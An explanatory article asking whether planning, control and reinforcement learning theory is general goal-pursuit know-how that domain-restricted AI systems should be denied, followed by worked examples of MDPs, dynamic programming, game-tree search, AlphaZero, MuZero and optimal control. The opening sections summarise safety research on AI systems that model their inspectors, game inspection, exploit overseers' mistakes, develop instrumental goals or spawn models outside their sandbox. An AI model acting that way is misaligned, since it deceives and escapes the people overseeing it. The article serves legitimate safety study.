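# Whether planning, control and reinforcement learning theory is general know-how for pursuing goals

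## The question and the basic ideas

Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of choosing actions over time. It includes dynamic programming (solving a long decision problem by breaking it into one-step problems), optimal control (choosing the inputs to a physical system to minimise a specified quantity), search through possible courses of action, and the theory of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards which actions work best). Mathematicians state its main results without reference to any particular environment. The same equations can cover a warehouse's stock orders, a rocket's course corrections and a game of chess, because the details of each problem enter only as symbols that the user has to fill in.

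That generality matters to some AI safety researchers, who would like to build domain-restricted systems, meaning AI systems that know and work on only certain subjects, such as physics and engineering. Such a system might design turbines or prove theorems while knowing too little about people, politics or its own situation to do much harm. Someone has to decide which knowledge to withhold from it. The mathematics of planning looks like know-how for pursuing any goal, which is a reason to withhold it. But control engineers learn it as students, so withholding it from a system built for engineering would be awkward.

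### Systems confined to science

The simplest version of the idea is STEM AI, which Hubinger (2020), then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for reading a network's internal workings) to make sure that it is not modelling anything outside those subjects. Hubinger thought that without detailed models of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick the people in charge of it. He also thought that the restriction might be acceptable to developers, since solving purely scientific problems such as protein folding could be enormously valuable.

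Hubinger pointed his readers to *Thoughts on Human Models* by Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) for the case against modelling people. Its main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people inspect its designs on made-up data before construction. If the system knows transit engineering but nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If the system also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have optimised partly for looking good, so passing inspection is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material.

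Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a faulty system with a good psychological model of people could use it to predict its overseers' mistakes, making the worst results of an ordinary bug worse. A detailed enough model of a person might also be able to suffer. And because humans pursue goals, a system that predicts them well is more likely to develop goal-pursuing parts, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought this increase was small. They acknowledged that leaving people out would be difficult. Transit networks exist for people to ride, so a task about one contains information about people, and even an abstract puzzle contains a little about whoever set it.

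The knowledge at issue in both papers is knowledge of humans. Planning theory is permitted, since it is mathematics and engineering. Yet Hubinger's reservations about STEM AI are closely related to planning. He thought that the best possible STEM systems would probably have "convergent instrumental goals", subgoals such as acquiring resources that serve almost any final aim, and that these would put them at odds with humans. The hope was that a model that never considers anything outside its sandbox would not reach that point in practice. Hubinger judged that this condition alone "isn't quite sufficient", because a model thinking only about things in its sandbox could still create other models that think about things outside it. He noted that every method for controlling what a trained model aims at has some problem of this sort, but he considered it especially bad here.

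He saw two ways to proceed. Developers could try to stop the model from running any internal optimisation, meaning any search for the output that does best by some objective. Or they could permit only myopic optimisation, where the model picks its output by a fixed standard, regardless of the consequences. Both safeguards apply to what the model does while it runs and have little to do with which textbooks are in its training data.

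In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) had earlier proposed stricter limits on what a system is given to learn. Developers would first compress a powerful learner into the smallest program that can still learn (MDL stands for minimum description length), which removes most of its stored knowledge. They would then teach copies of this program one speciality each, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft, while controlling the information that goes in, which he called knowledge metering. Metering is most likely to work for facts that could have been otherwise, such as the vocabulary of English, because a system cannot derive them from first principles and will not know them unless it receives them.

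Other writers propose data filtering, which leaves the model general but removes particular subjects from its training text. *On excluding dangerous information from training* argues for leaving out knowledge that enables cyberattacks or biological harm. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues for removing writing on AI alignment and, in the bluntest version of its proposal, the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. Dropping those papers would also remove a good deal of reinforcement learning theory, but as a side effect. The author wants to withhold knowledge of how people train and test AI systems, which the author thinks a deceptive system would need.

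None of these proposals singles out planning theory for removal. The question comes up because their reasoning, that a system cannot misuse what it does not know, seems to apply to planning at least as well as to psychology or virology.

There are also more ordinary reasons to specialise a model. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends single-domain models in engineering for reliability, since a model for structural analysis that cannot handle other questions is less likely to give confident wrong answers to them. The Polymathic AI project aims for better predictions by training a model on "all the science data you can get", according to Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025). Neither effort is meant to keep a system from pursuing goals of its own.

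### States, actions and beliefs

The basic object of the theory is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites Richard Bellman's 1957 work for it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) lists the standard parts of an MDP as states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The table illustrates these, along with policy and value, using the example of keeping a houseplant alive.

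| Term | Meaning | The houseplant |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation, in as much detail as the future depends on | The soil at the roots is moist or dry |
| Action | What the decision-maker can do | Water, or wait |
| Transition | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Watering leaves the soil moist tomorrow. Without water, moist soil dries out overnight with probability 0.3, and dry soil stays dry |
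| Reward | A number for how good each step is | 2 points for a day that begins with moist soil, less 1 point for the bother of watering |
| Discount factor | What a point is worth if it comes one step later | 0.9 |
| Policy | A rule that picks an action in each state | "Water when dry, otherwise wait" |
| Value | The expected total of future rewards, after discounting, from a given state under a given policy | About 13.6 points from moist soil, under the policy above |

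The value in the last row comes from two equations. Under the policy of watering only when the soil is dry,

V(moist) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.7 × V(moist) + 0.3 × V(dry)]

V(dry) = −1 + 0.9 × V(moist)

Each equation adds today's points to the discounted value of the soil's state tomorrow. Solving the pair gives about 13.6 points from a moist start and 11.3 from a dry one. Watering every day yields only 10 and 8, because the gardener loses points on water that the plant does not need, and never watering yields 5.4 and 0. With two states and two actions, there are only four fixed rules of this kind, and watering only when the soil is dry is the best.

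The example so far assumes that the gardener can see the state, but real gardeners cannot see the roots and have to go by how the surface feels. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the decision-maker gets only imperfect signals of the state. It adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation given the state and the last action. Suppose the surface feels dry with probability 0.8 when the roots are dry and 0.3 when they are moist.

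Suppose now that the soil was certainly moist yesterday and the gardener waited. Before touching anything, the gardener should give dry roots a probability of 0.3. The surface feels dry. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.53

and had the surface felt moist, the answer would have been about 0.11. This probability distribution over the possible states, 0.53 for dry and 0.47 for moist, is the belief state. A policy for a POMDP picks an action for each belief, for instance by watering whenever the probability of dry roots passes some threshold.

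According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the belief state is a sufficient statistic for the optimal policy, so the gardener can discard the history of touching and watering and choose just as well from the current belief. One can therefore treat the beliefs themselves as states. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) describes how this turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP with nothing hidden. The reward for an action becomes its average over the states that might be the true one (waiting now earns about 0.9 points on average), and Bayes' rule gives the transitions. However, the soil's two conditions have become a continuum of possible beliefs, and *Reinforcement Learning* calls computing the belief state and the resulting best policy "wildly intractable" in general.

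All the numbers in this example came from outside the theory, which contributed a way of combining them. The drying rate is a fact about soil, the reliability of the surface is a fact about soil and fingertips, and the points express what the gardener wants.

### What "can plan" may mean

People use the phrase "general know-how for pursuing goals" to mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement over planning theory depends on which one they mean.

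A student who knows the theory can derive the value equations above, prove that a best policy exists and explain belief states, without ever having done a practical task such as keeping a houseplant alive. An AI system that answers exam questions on optimal control has this kind of knowledge.

Having an accurate world model is separate from knowing the theory. A world model is whatever predicts how the environment will respond to actions. An experienced nursery worker may know how fast each kind of soil dries and what a missed week of watering does to a fern, but may never have heard of a Markov decision process.

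A planning loop is a process that repeatedly observes, chooses an action towards a goal, acts and revises its plan. An irrigation controller runs one when it checks the soil and the weather forecast every morning and reschedules the watering. The controller does not contain the theory of planning or control, although its designer may have used plenty of it.

Developers would have to deal with each of these differently. Filtering out textbooks on dynamic programming targets knowledge of the theory, while filtering out facts about human behaviour makes the world model less detailed. To prevent a planning loop, developers have to address how the system runs and what it can do, as Hubinger's two remedies do.

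The boundaries are less clear than the houseplant example suggests. Hubinger considered another proposal, in which developers train a model only to predict and then extract its knowledge instead of letting it act. He doubted that prediction and optimisation can be separated so neatly. He thought a world model that can answer the question "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x" would quite likely have to run some kind of optimisation to do so. Developers would then have to rule out such questions, get the answers without optimisation, or make the answers safe in some other way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by contrast, bases its design for a "Scientist AI" on a distinction between predicting agents and being one.

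Engineering is hard to separate from planning because design is itself a search for means to an end. In the design system that Drexler sketched, one component proposes designs, another tests them in simulation and scores them, and the cycle repeats until a design is good enough. He conceded that means-ends analysis forms a continuum that, viewed abstractly, includes both "circuit design and strategic planning".

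### Three possible answers

Should a domain-restricted system go without planning theory? One answer is yes, because the theory is a general capability, useful for any goal in any environment, including goals that nobody intended, and developers should withhold it as they would other dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "autonomous action and planning" among the capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control. But that refers to systems that plan, so this answer also depends on the claim that reading about planning helps to produce such systems.

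On a second view, the theory has no effect until something supplies a world model, a goal and the means to act. Drexler's outline of how a dangerous system might arise includes similar ingredients: the system gains broad knowledge of the world, develops explicit long-range goals, makes plans of global scope and has effective means of carrying them out. If the danger comes from these ingredients, developers should focus on them rather than on the equations.

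The remaining answer is that nobody can withhold the theory and still have a capable scientific system. The sciences may already contain it. Drexler presumed that any knowledge a minimal general learner must keep falls within the formal sciences, among which he listed mathematics, computer science and systems science. Sequential decision theory belongs to these fields. Training may also recreate the theory, if a system that becomes good enough at hard problems acquires ways of planning that no text taught it. A sufficiently able reasoner can work out a theorem from its premises, which it cannot do with the vocabulary of English.

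## Dynamic programming and search

The gardener had only four fixed rules to compare, but most problems have far too many to check one by one. Someone who chooses between two actions on each of 30 days faces over a billion possible sequences. If chance affects the outcome, even a complete list of sequences is not enough, because the right action on the tenth day depends on what has happened by then.

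Dynamic programming can find the best plan without listing every possible one. Bellman (1954) gave an overview of the method, which he had developed at the RAND Corporation, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*. He blamed the difficulty of comparing whole plans on "a demand for too much information". People only need a rule that gives the next decision from the current state, rather than a plan that settles every later decision in advance. Bellman derived such rules from what he called the principle of optimality. Under this principle, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for someone starting from the state it led to. For example, if the quickest route from Edinburgh to London goes through York, then the part after York must be the quickest route from York to London. Otherwise the traveller could reach London sooner by taking a quicker route from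 York.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Suppose someone already knows the best value obtainable from every state they might be in tomorrow. Today's choice is then a one-step problem: add each action's immediate reward to the discounted average of tomorrow's values, and take the action with the largest total. In symbols, this is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

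Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The houseplant equations had the same form without the "max", because they described a rule the gardener had already chosen. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard results that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the equation has exactly one solution and a single fixed policy is best from every state.

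Among the uses Bellman listed for his theory was deciding when factories should replace their machinery. In a very small version of that problem, a machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine pays 10 a day and wears it out with probability 0.2. Running a worn one pays 4 and leaves it worn. A repair takes a day, costs 5 and makes the machine good again. The discount factor is 0.9. Repairing a good machine is pointless, so the equations are

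V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(good) + 0.2 × V(worn)]

V(worn) = the larger of 4 + 0.9 × V(worn) and −5 + 0.9 × V(good)

The unknown values are on both sides of the equations, and the second equation contains a choice. Value iteration solves the equations by repeated guessing. It starts with any guess, such as zero for both states, puts it into the right-hand sides, and uses the results as the next guess.

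| Round | Good | Worn, if run | Worn, if repaired | Better when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −5 | Run |
| 2 | 17.9 | 7.6 | 4.0 | Run |
| 3 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 11.1 | Repair |
| 4 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 16.8 | Repair |
| 10 | 51.8 | 36.7 | 39.1 | Repair |
| 50 | 76.7 | 61.6 | 64.0 | Repair |
| Limit | 77.1 | 62.0 | 64.4 | Repair |

When the values start at zero, round 3 gives the best total for someone with three days left. A repair is worthwhile only if at least three days remain. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, found the same effect with an office robot that can fetch either mail or coffee. Delivering mail always succeeds but earns less than delivering coffee, which succeeds only 30% of the time. With two actions left, the robot should pick up the mail, but with three it should get the coffee, because it can then try twice to deliver it. The best action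 therefore depends on the planning horizon, which someone has to choose when defining the problem.

The guesses settle down because each round of calculation shrinks the gap between different starting guesses by a tenth. Suppose two engineers do the same calculation, one starting from 0 for both states and the other from 100. After one round, the first has 10 and 4 and the second has 100 and 94, so the gap has fallen from 100 to 90. After another round it is 81.

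Both engineers add the same rewards, so the rewards cancel when we compare their results. Both also average over the same next states, and averaging cannot enlarge the largest gap between their figures, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Taking the better of two actions cannot enlarge it either, because if the engineers' figures for each action differ by at most some amount, their maximums also differ by at most that amount. Multiplying by 0.9 then shrinks the largest gap to at most 0.9 of its previous size each round. Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction.

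A round of value iteration leaves the true values unchanged, so they can take the place of the second engineer's values. After k rounds, the error is at most γᵏ times the error of the first guess. For the machine, the error starts at 77.1 and is below 0.4 after 50 rounds. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here and would be 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, this bound does not depend on the number of states, although each round takes longer with more states. *CertRL* (2020) formalised the argument in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

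Bellman pointed out that the values matter less than the policy that produces them, and that it may be wiser to improve the policy directly, as policy iteration does. If the initial policy is never to repair, a good machine is worth 61.4 and a worn one 40. Repairing a worn machine once and then following the old policy would be worth −5 + 0.9 × 61.4, or about 50.3. This is more than 40, so the new policy is to repair worn machines. Its values are 77.1 and 64.4, and the calculation ends because no further switch improves them. Boutilier and colleagues report that policy iteration usually needs many fewer rounds than value iteration, but each round takes more computation.

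### The same method with other labels

If a worn machine earns 7 a day instead of 4, running it forever is worth 70, and a good machine is worth 80.7. Repairing the worn machine is worth −5 + 0.9 × 80.7, or about 67.6, so the best policy is never to repair. Repair stops being worthwhile when a worn machine earns more than about 6.4 a day. Lowering the discount factor to 0.5 while keeping the worn machine's earnings at 4 also makes repair a mistake, because the benefit comes too late to count for much.

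The calculation doesn't depend on what the states and actions are called. The states could be a plentiful and a depleted fish stock, and the actions fishing and closing the fishery for a season to restock it. They could also be a calibrated and a drifting spectrometer, with a choice between taking measurements and recalibrating. The equations and values would be the same. With a payoff of 4, the fishery should close when the stock is depleted, and with 7 it should keep fishing the depleted stock indefinitely. Someone who knows the theory perfectly but nothing about fish can't tell which case applies. The method also leaves out anything not included in the payoffs, such as the effect on seabirds.

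Economists use the same technique on problems that look different. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) applies it to the choice between accepting a wage permanently and waiting for another offer, and its proof that the iteration converges is almost word for word the one above.

The method of dynamic programming generalizes better than the solutions it produces. One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and a digging machine that may break in either of them. The best rule is simply to dig wherever the ratio of expected gain to expected loss is larger. But Bellman added that Karlin and Shapiro had found a counterexample in a more complicated decision process. Someone who applied the gold-mine rule elsewhere could therefore get the wrong answer, and going back to the Bellman equation would mean working out the new problem from the beginning.

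### Searching from where you are

Value iteration computes a value for every state, including states the agent will never reach. When the starting state is known, searching forward from it often takes less computation. Boutilier and colleagues describe forward search as a "directed" form of value iteration because it examines only states reachable from the starting state.

A*, pronounced "A star", is the best-known method for finding a path to a goal that minimizes a total, such as distance or time. For each partial path, it adds the total so far to an estimate of the amount remaining, called a heuristic, and it always extends the path with the smallest sum. If the heuristic never exceeds the true remaining amount, the first complete path that A* selects for extension has the smallest possible total.

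Suppose a driver can leave town through Ashby, which is 4 km away, or through Barton, which is 6 km away. In a straight line, the goal is 10 km from Ashby and 5 km from Barton. Adding the two distances gives 14 km for Ashby and 11 km for Barton, so A* searches beyond Barton first and finds a 7 km road from there to the goal, for a total of 13 km. Any route through Ashby must be at least 14 km long, so the search can stop without examining any road beyond Ashby.

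A* searches less because it uses the straight-line distance to the goal, which is a fact about geography. With an estimate of zero everywhere, it still finds the shortest path but has to search in all directions. Straight-line distance does not apply to chemical synthesis, so someone has to come up with another estimate of how far one molecule is from another.

In two-player games, the search must also account for an opponent. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the classic design of chess programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. One part of the program looks ahead through the possible moves, and another scores the positions reached. The program chooses its move on the assumption that each side will make its best reply, a procedure known as minimax. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this design, and its scoring part contained a great deal of human chess knowledge.

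In Go this approach worked badly. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, does better by sampling. It looks at some lines of play many times and at others hardly at all. In its original form, the program scored a position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. One round of the search, called a simulation, has these steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, follow moves that have done well so far or that the program has rarely tried, until you reach a position that is not yet in the tree.
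2. **Expansion.** Add that position to the tree and estimate its value.
3. **Backup.** Pass the estimate back along the path, updating the visit count and the average value of every move on it.

After many simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. A common rule for selection picks the move with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is a prior guess at how good it is, and c is a constant of about 1.25. Suppose that the program has run 100 simulations. It has tried one move 80 times, with an average of 0.60 and a prior of 0.6, and another 20 times, with an average of 0.50 and a prior of 0.4. Their scores are about 0.69 and 0.74. The next simulation goes to the move that looks worse, because the program has less evidence about it.

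Plaat writes that tree search made Go programs much stronger, but that they still played below world-champion level for another ten years. Researchers had the planning method throughout that decade but lacked a good way to judge positions.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a neural network to judge positions. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost no adjustment between games. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Tree search uses both to look ahead, with 800 simulations per move in training. The program plays itself, and the network learns to predict the search's choices and the final results, which improves the next search. *Finding the Time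 to Think* (2026) calls this cycle expert iteration.

AlphaZero, trained from random initial settings, beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It also won 90 of 100 games against the champion shogi program Elmo and lost eight. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network concentrated the search on promising moves.

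AlphaZero is probably the best evidence that planning can be general know-how, since it used one procedure to master three games that had each taken specialists decades of work. Still, DeepMind gave it perfect knowledge of each game's rules, which the search used to work out the result of each move it considered. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, so the skill learned at chess did not carry over to shogi.

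MuZero searches without using the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaces them with a learned world model that has three parts. The first turns the program's observations into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The search runs entirely inside this model, although the program still gets the legal moves in the actual position from the environment.

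MuZero's training adjusts the model's internal states only until they predict rewards, values and moves accurately, so the states need not resemble a board. A model trained this way is fitted to one reward. MuZero's chess model need not represent anything that does not affect who wins, so it could be of little use for pursuing a different goal with the same pieces.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. The main Atari result took 20 billion frames of play per game, which is more than ten years at normal speed. Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied how long the trained program could search. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, the gains were small and ended at around 100 simulations. The researchers attributed this to a less accurate model, which limits how much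 extra planning can help. MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to no lookahead, apparently because the network had already learned much of what the search found during training.

Later work has mostly removed particular limits of MuZero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several successors, including EfficientZero, which learns from much less play; Sampled MuZero, which handles very large sets of actions; and Stochastic MuZero, which handles chance events. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents MuZero as a standard framework for planning in environments whose rules nobody has written down. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero-style learning in linear systems with random noise, a setting simple enough to allow proofs about when it works.

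### What the recipe leaves open

Before any of these methods can start, someone has to decide what counts as a state. "Good" and "worn" are enough only if the chance of wearing out is the same every day. If a machine becomes less reliable the longer it runs after a repair, the state must also include the number of days since the last repair. Boutilier and colleagues stress that the Markov property is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. If their robot must not leave mail waiting for more than ten minutes, its designer has to add the waiting time to the state. They note that analysts often build such models by hand, leaving out whatever they consider irrelevant, and this takes knowledge of offices or machines.

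Dynamic programming also needs the transition probabilities, such as the 0.2 in the machine example, which would come from maintenance records. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* calls the problem "planning" when the transitions and rewards are already known, and is mostly about how much data a learner needs when they are not. Chess has exact rules, and a computer can easily run an Atari game billions of times, but a factory cannot wear out a million machines to collect data. Leaving out an explicit model may not avoid the problem, because some theorems in control theory imply that a good controller must contain a model in some form.

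The theory does even less to determine the reward, since the Bellman equation works equally well whichever reward is chosen. The same monograph assumes throughout that the learner knows the reward function in advance, though it notes that this assumption can often be relaxed. In a board game the reward is the result, and in Atari it is the score on the screen. Most work in science and engineering has no such number until somebody decides, for example, how much a measurement is worth compared with the wear on the instrument.

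Computing time is also a problem. The number of steps in a round of value iteration is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That is trivial when there are few states, but 20 yes-or-no features give about a million states and a trillion steps per action. Sampling reduces the work, but a lot can remain. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. In many settings, the environment also changes while the program is planning. *Finding the Time to Think* has programs learn how long to plan in such settings. The program commits to its next few actions and plans from the state they will lead to. To find that state, its search has to simulate the committed actions exactly, which requires a perfect simulator.

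## The mathematics that optimal control shares with mechanics

The Bellman equation divides time into separate steps, such as days in a factory or moves in a game. A spacecraft's thrust can change at any instant, so control engineers often shrink the step length to zero. The Bellman equation then becomes a differential equation, nearly identical to one that physicists have used since the 1830s to describe moving bodies. Training an AI system on physics therefore also teaches it a good part of control theory.

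### From the fastest slide to the maximum principle

In 1696 Johann Bernoulli challenged other mathematicians to find the curve along which a body slides from one point to a lower one in the shortest time. Sussmann and Willems argue in *300 Years of Optimal Control* (1997) that optimal control began with this problem, though most people date it to the 1950s. Bernoulli asked for the best path of something that moves, rather than the best shape, as in earlier problems.

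Bernoulli solved the problem of fastest descent by treating the falling body as a ray of light. Pierre de Fermat had shown that the law of refraction follows if light always takes the fastest path. Bernoulli cut the plane into thin horizontal strips, gave light in each strip the speed of a body that had fallen to that height, and applied the law at each boundary. As the strips get thinner, the ray's path approaches a cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel.

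Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange later found a general equation for problems in which a quantity L adds up along a path. Its solutions are the stationary paths, where a slight bend leaves the total unchanged to first order. Mechanics uses the same equation, with L equal to kinetic energy minus potential energy. The total is then called the action, and a body follows a path that makes the action stationary. Physicists call this the principle of least action.

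William Rowan Hamilton rewrote the equation as a pair, one for position x and one for momentum p:

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂x

Here H, the Hamiltonian, is usually the body's total energy. Hamilton obtained it by expressing the velocity in terms of x and p, which eliminated velocity as a separate variable. Sussmann and Willems think this was a missed opportunity. If Hamilton had kept the velocity as a variable u and written H = p × u − L, the known conditions for a minimum would have required H to have zero slope and no upward curvature in u. That strongly suggests that H is at a maximum. Karl Weierstrass proved this later in the nineteenth century, but his notation hid how simple the result was.

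Lev Pontryagin and his group in the Soviet Union announced the maximum principle in the 1950s. It allows an action u to affect the state through any dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u), and it allows limits on u, such as an engine's maximum thrust. With L as the cost per unit of time, the Hamiltonian becomes

H(x, u, p) = p × f(x, u) − L(x, u)

If a path has the lowest possible total cost, then there is a costate p(t) for which Hamilton's two equations hold and u maximises H at every moment. (Some exceptional cases need an extra constant in front of L.) The costate is the rate at which the remaining cost would fall as the state increased. Maximising H balances how much an action reduces the remaining cost against its immediate cost.

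A car has to cover 100 metres in the shortest time, starting and ending at rest, and its acceleration u is limited to 4 metres per second each second in either direction. The quantity to minimise is elapsed time, which grows by 1 every second. The state consists of position and velocity v, so there are two costates, p₁ and p₂, and H = p₁ × v + p₂ × u − 1. H is largest with full acceleration when p₂ is positive and with full braking when p₂ is negative. Hamilton's equations make p₁ constant and p₂ a straight line in time, so p₂ changes sign at most once. The fastest plan is therefore to accelerate fully for five seconds and then brake fully for five. Setting the slope of H in u to zero would not have found this plan, because H is a straight line in u.

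### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Bellman's approach starts from the cost-to-go V(x, t), the lowest cost that anyone can achieve from state x at time t. Writing the Bellman equation for a very short interval, and letting the interval shrink to zero, gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

−∂V/∂t = min over actions u of [ L(x, u) + f(x, u) × ∂V/∂x ]

Random disturbances add one more term inside the brackets, which is half their variance per unit of time multiplied by the second derivative of V. Kappen (2005) derives this term in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*. If two opponents control the system, one minimising and the other maximising, the equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

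Without disturbances, writing S for −V turns the equation into

∂S/∂t + H(x, ∂S/∂x) = 0

where H is the Hamiltonian after the best u has gone into it. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi equation of mechanics, in which S is the action that a body accumulates on its way to position x at time t. The minus sign appears because physicists count the action so far and control theorists count the cost still to come.

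| Mechanics | Optimal control |
|---|---|
| Kinetic minus potential energy | Cost per unit of time |
| Action along a path | Total cost along a path |
| Momentum | Costate |
| Hamiltonian | Control Hamiltonian, maximised over the action |
| Hamilton's equations | Pontryagin's equations for state and costate |
| Action as a function of position and time | Cost-to-go, with the opposite sign |
| Hamilton-Jacobi equation | Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation |
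| Momentum is the slope of the action | Costate is minus the slope of the cost-to-go |

The last row connects Pontryagin's theory to Bellman's. *An Optimal Control Perspective on Classical and Quantum Physical Systems* (2020) makes the same identification without the minus sign, because it maximises a benefit.

### One problem solved both ways

Suppose a system should stay near x = 0 and can be corrected at speed u, so that dx/dt = u. The penalty per unit of time is x² for being away from zero plus u² for the correction. The problem is to minimise the integral of x² + u² over all future time.

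Because there is no deadline, V depends only on x, and Bellman's equation is

0 = min over u of [ x² + u² + u × V′(x) ]

The bracket is smallest when u = −V′(x)/2. Substituting this gives V′(x)² = 4x². The cost cannot be negative, so V = x² and u = −x, which means moving towards zero at a speed equal to the distance from it. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is 1.

Pontryagin's Hamiltonian is H = p × u − x² − u². It is largest when u = p/2, and Hamilton's equations give dx/dt = p/2 and dp/dt = 2x. Together they give

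x″ = x

where x″ is the acceleration. A frictionless ball near the top of a smooth hill obeys this equation, with x as its distance from the top. In physicists' terms it moves in an inverted quadratic potential. The solutions combine a growing part, eᵗ, with a shrinking part, e⁻ᵗ. Any growing part would make the total cost infinite, so the answer must be x = x₀e⁻ᵗ, where x₀ is the starting point. This again means u = −x. The costate is −2x, which is minus the slope of V, as the table says it should be.

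In the picture of the hill, the best path is that of a ball rolling up with exactly enough speed to approach the top without ever passing it. A ball starting at x = 1 needs a speed of 1. With a speed of 0.9, it turns back and is 7.4 units from the top after 5 units of time. With a speed of 1.1, it rolls over the top and is about as far away on the other side at that time. Solutions of Pontryagin's equations can be just as sensitive to the starting value of the costate, which is one reason the equations can be hard to solve on a computer.

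Bellman's answer covers every state, so the rule u = −x still applies if a gust of wind moves the system. Pontryagin's method gives one path from one starting point, but it often takes much less computation. Kappen points out that a system with n state variables needs 2n ordinary differential equations in Pontryagin's method and a partial differential equation in n dimensions in Bellman's. With six variables, Pontryagin's method has twelve equations, while a grid for Bellman's with 100 values for each variable has a trillion points.

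A deadline changes the best action, as it did for the worn machine. If costs stop counting at a fixed time, the best action under Kappen's general solution is −x multiplied by the hyperbolic tangent of the time left. The hyperbolic tangent is 0.995 with three units of time left and only 0.46 with half a unit left.

### Control by averaging over random paths

Kappen found a large class of noisy problems in which a change of variable makes Bellman's equation linear. The dynamics and the cost of each state can be arbitrarily complicated, but the action must enter the dynamics linearly and its cost must be quadratic. Noise must also act in the same directions as control, and control must have a lower cost in directions with more noise. Defining ψ by V = −λ log ψ, where λ is the noise variance times the weight on the control cost, then removes the nonlinear terms. Kappen notes that Erwin Schrödinger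 used the same transformation to relate the Hamilton-Jacobi equation to his equation for quantum mechanics.

The solution, known as path-integral control, comes from simulating the system without control. Each run drifts at random, accumulates a cost and receives a weight of e^(−cost/λ). The best action now is the weighted average of the runs' initial random pushes. Statistical physicists weight the states of a gas by energy and temperature in the same way, and V corresponds to free energy.

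The analogy helped Kappen find that noise can make it better to delay a choice. In one of his examples, a particle at x = 0.5 drifts towards a wall with narrow gaps at +1 and −1. Without noise, it should head for the nearer gap immediately. With a noise variance of 1 and two units of time left, Kappen's formula gives a velocity of −0.13, so the particle should move back towards the middle, because noise may still carry it to either gap. With half a unit left, the formula gives +0.52, so the particle should head for the nearer gap. The change from waiting to choosing is a phase transition like those in magnets. In another example, a sober spider should cross a lake by a narrow bridge, but a drunken one should walk around the lake because it would probably fall off.

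*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the method's later use in robot learning. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes a version for systems that move in steps, called linearly solvable Markov decision processes. The decision-maker chooses the transition probabilities directly, with a penalty for how far they depart from those the system would have without control. This penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For example, if heads carries a penalty of 1, tails carries none and the coin is naturally fair, the best choice is to bias the coin until heads comes up 27% of the time. Removing heads altogether would increase the divergence penalty by more than it reduced the penalty from heads.

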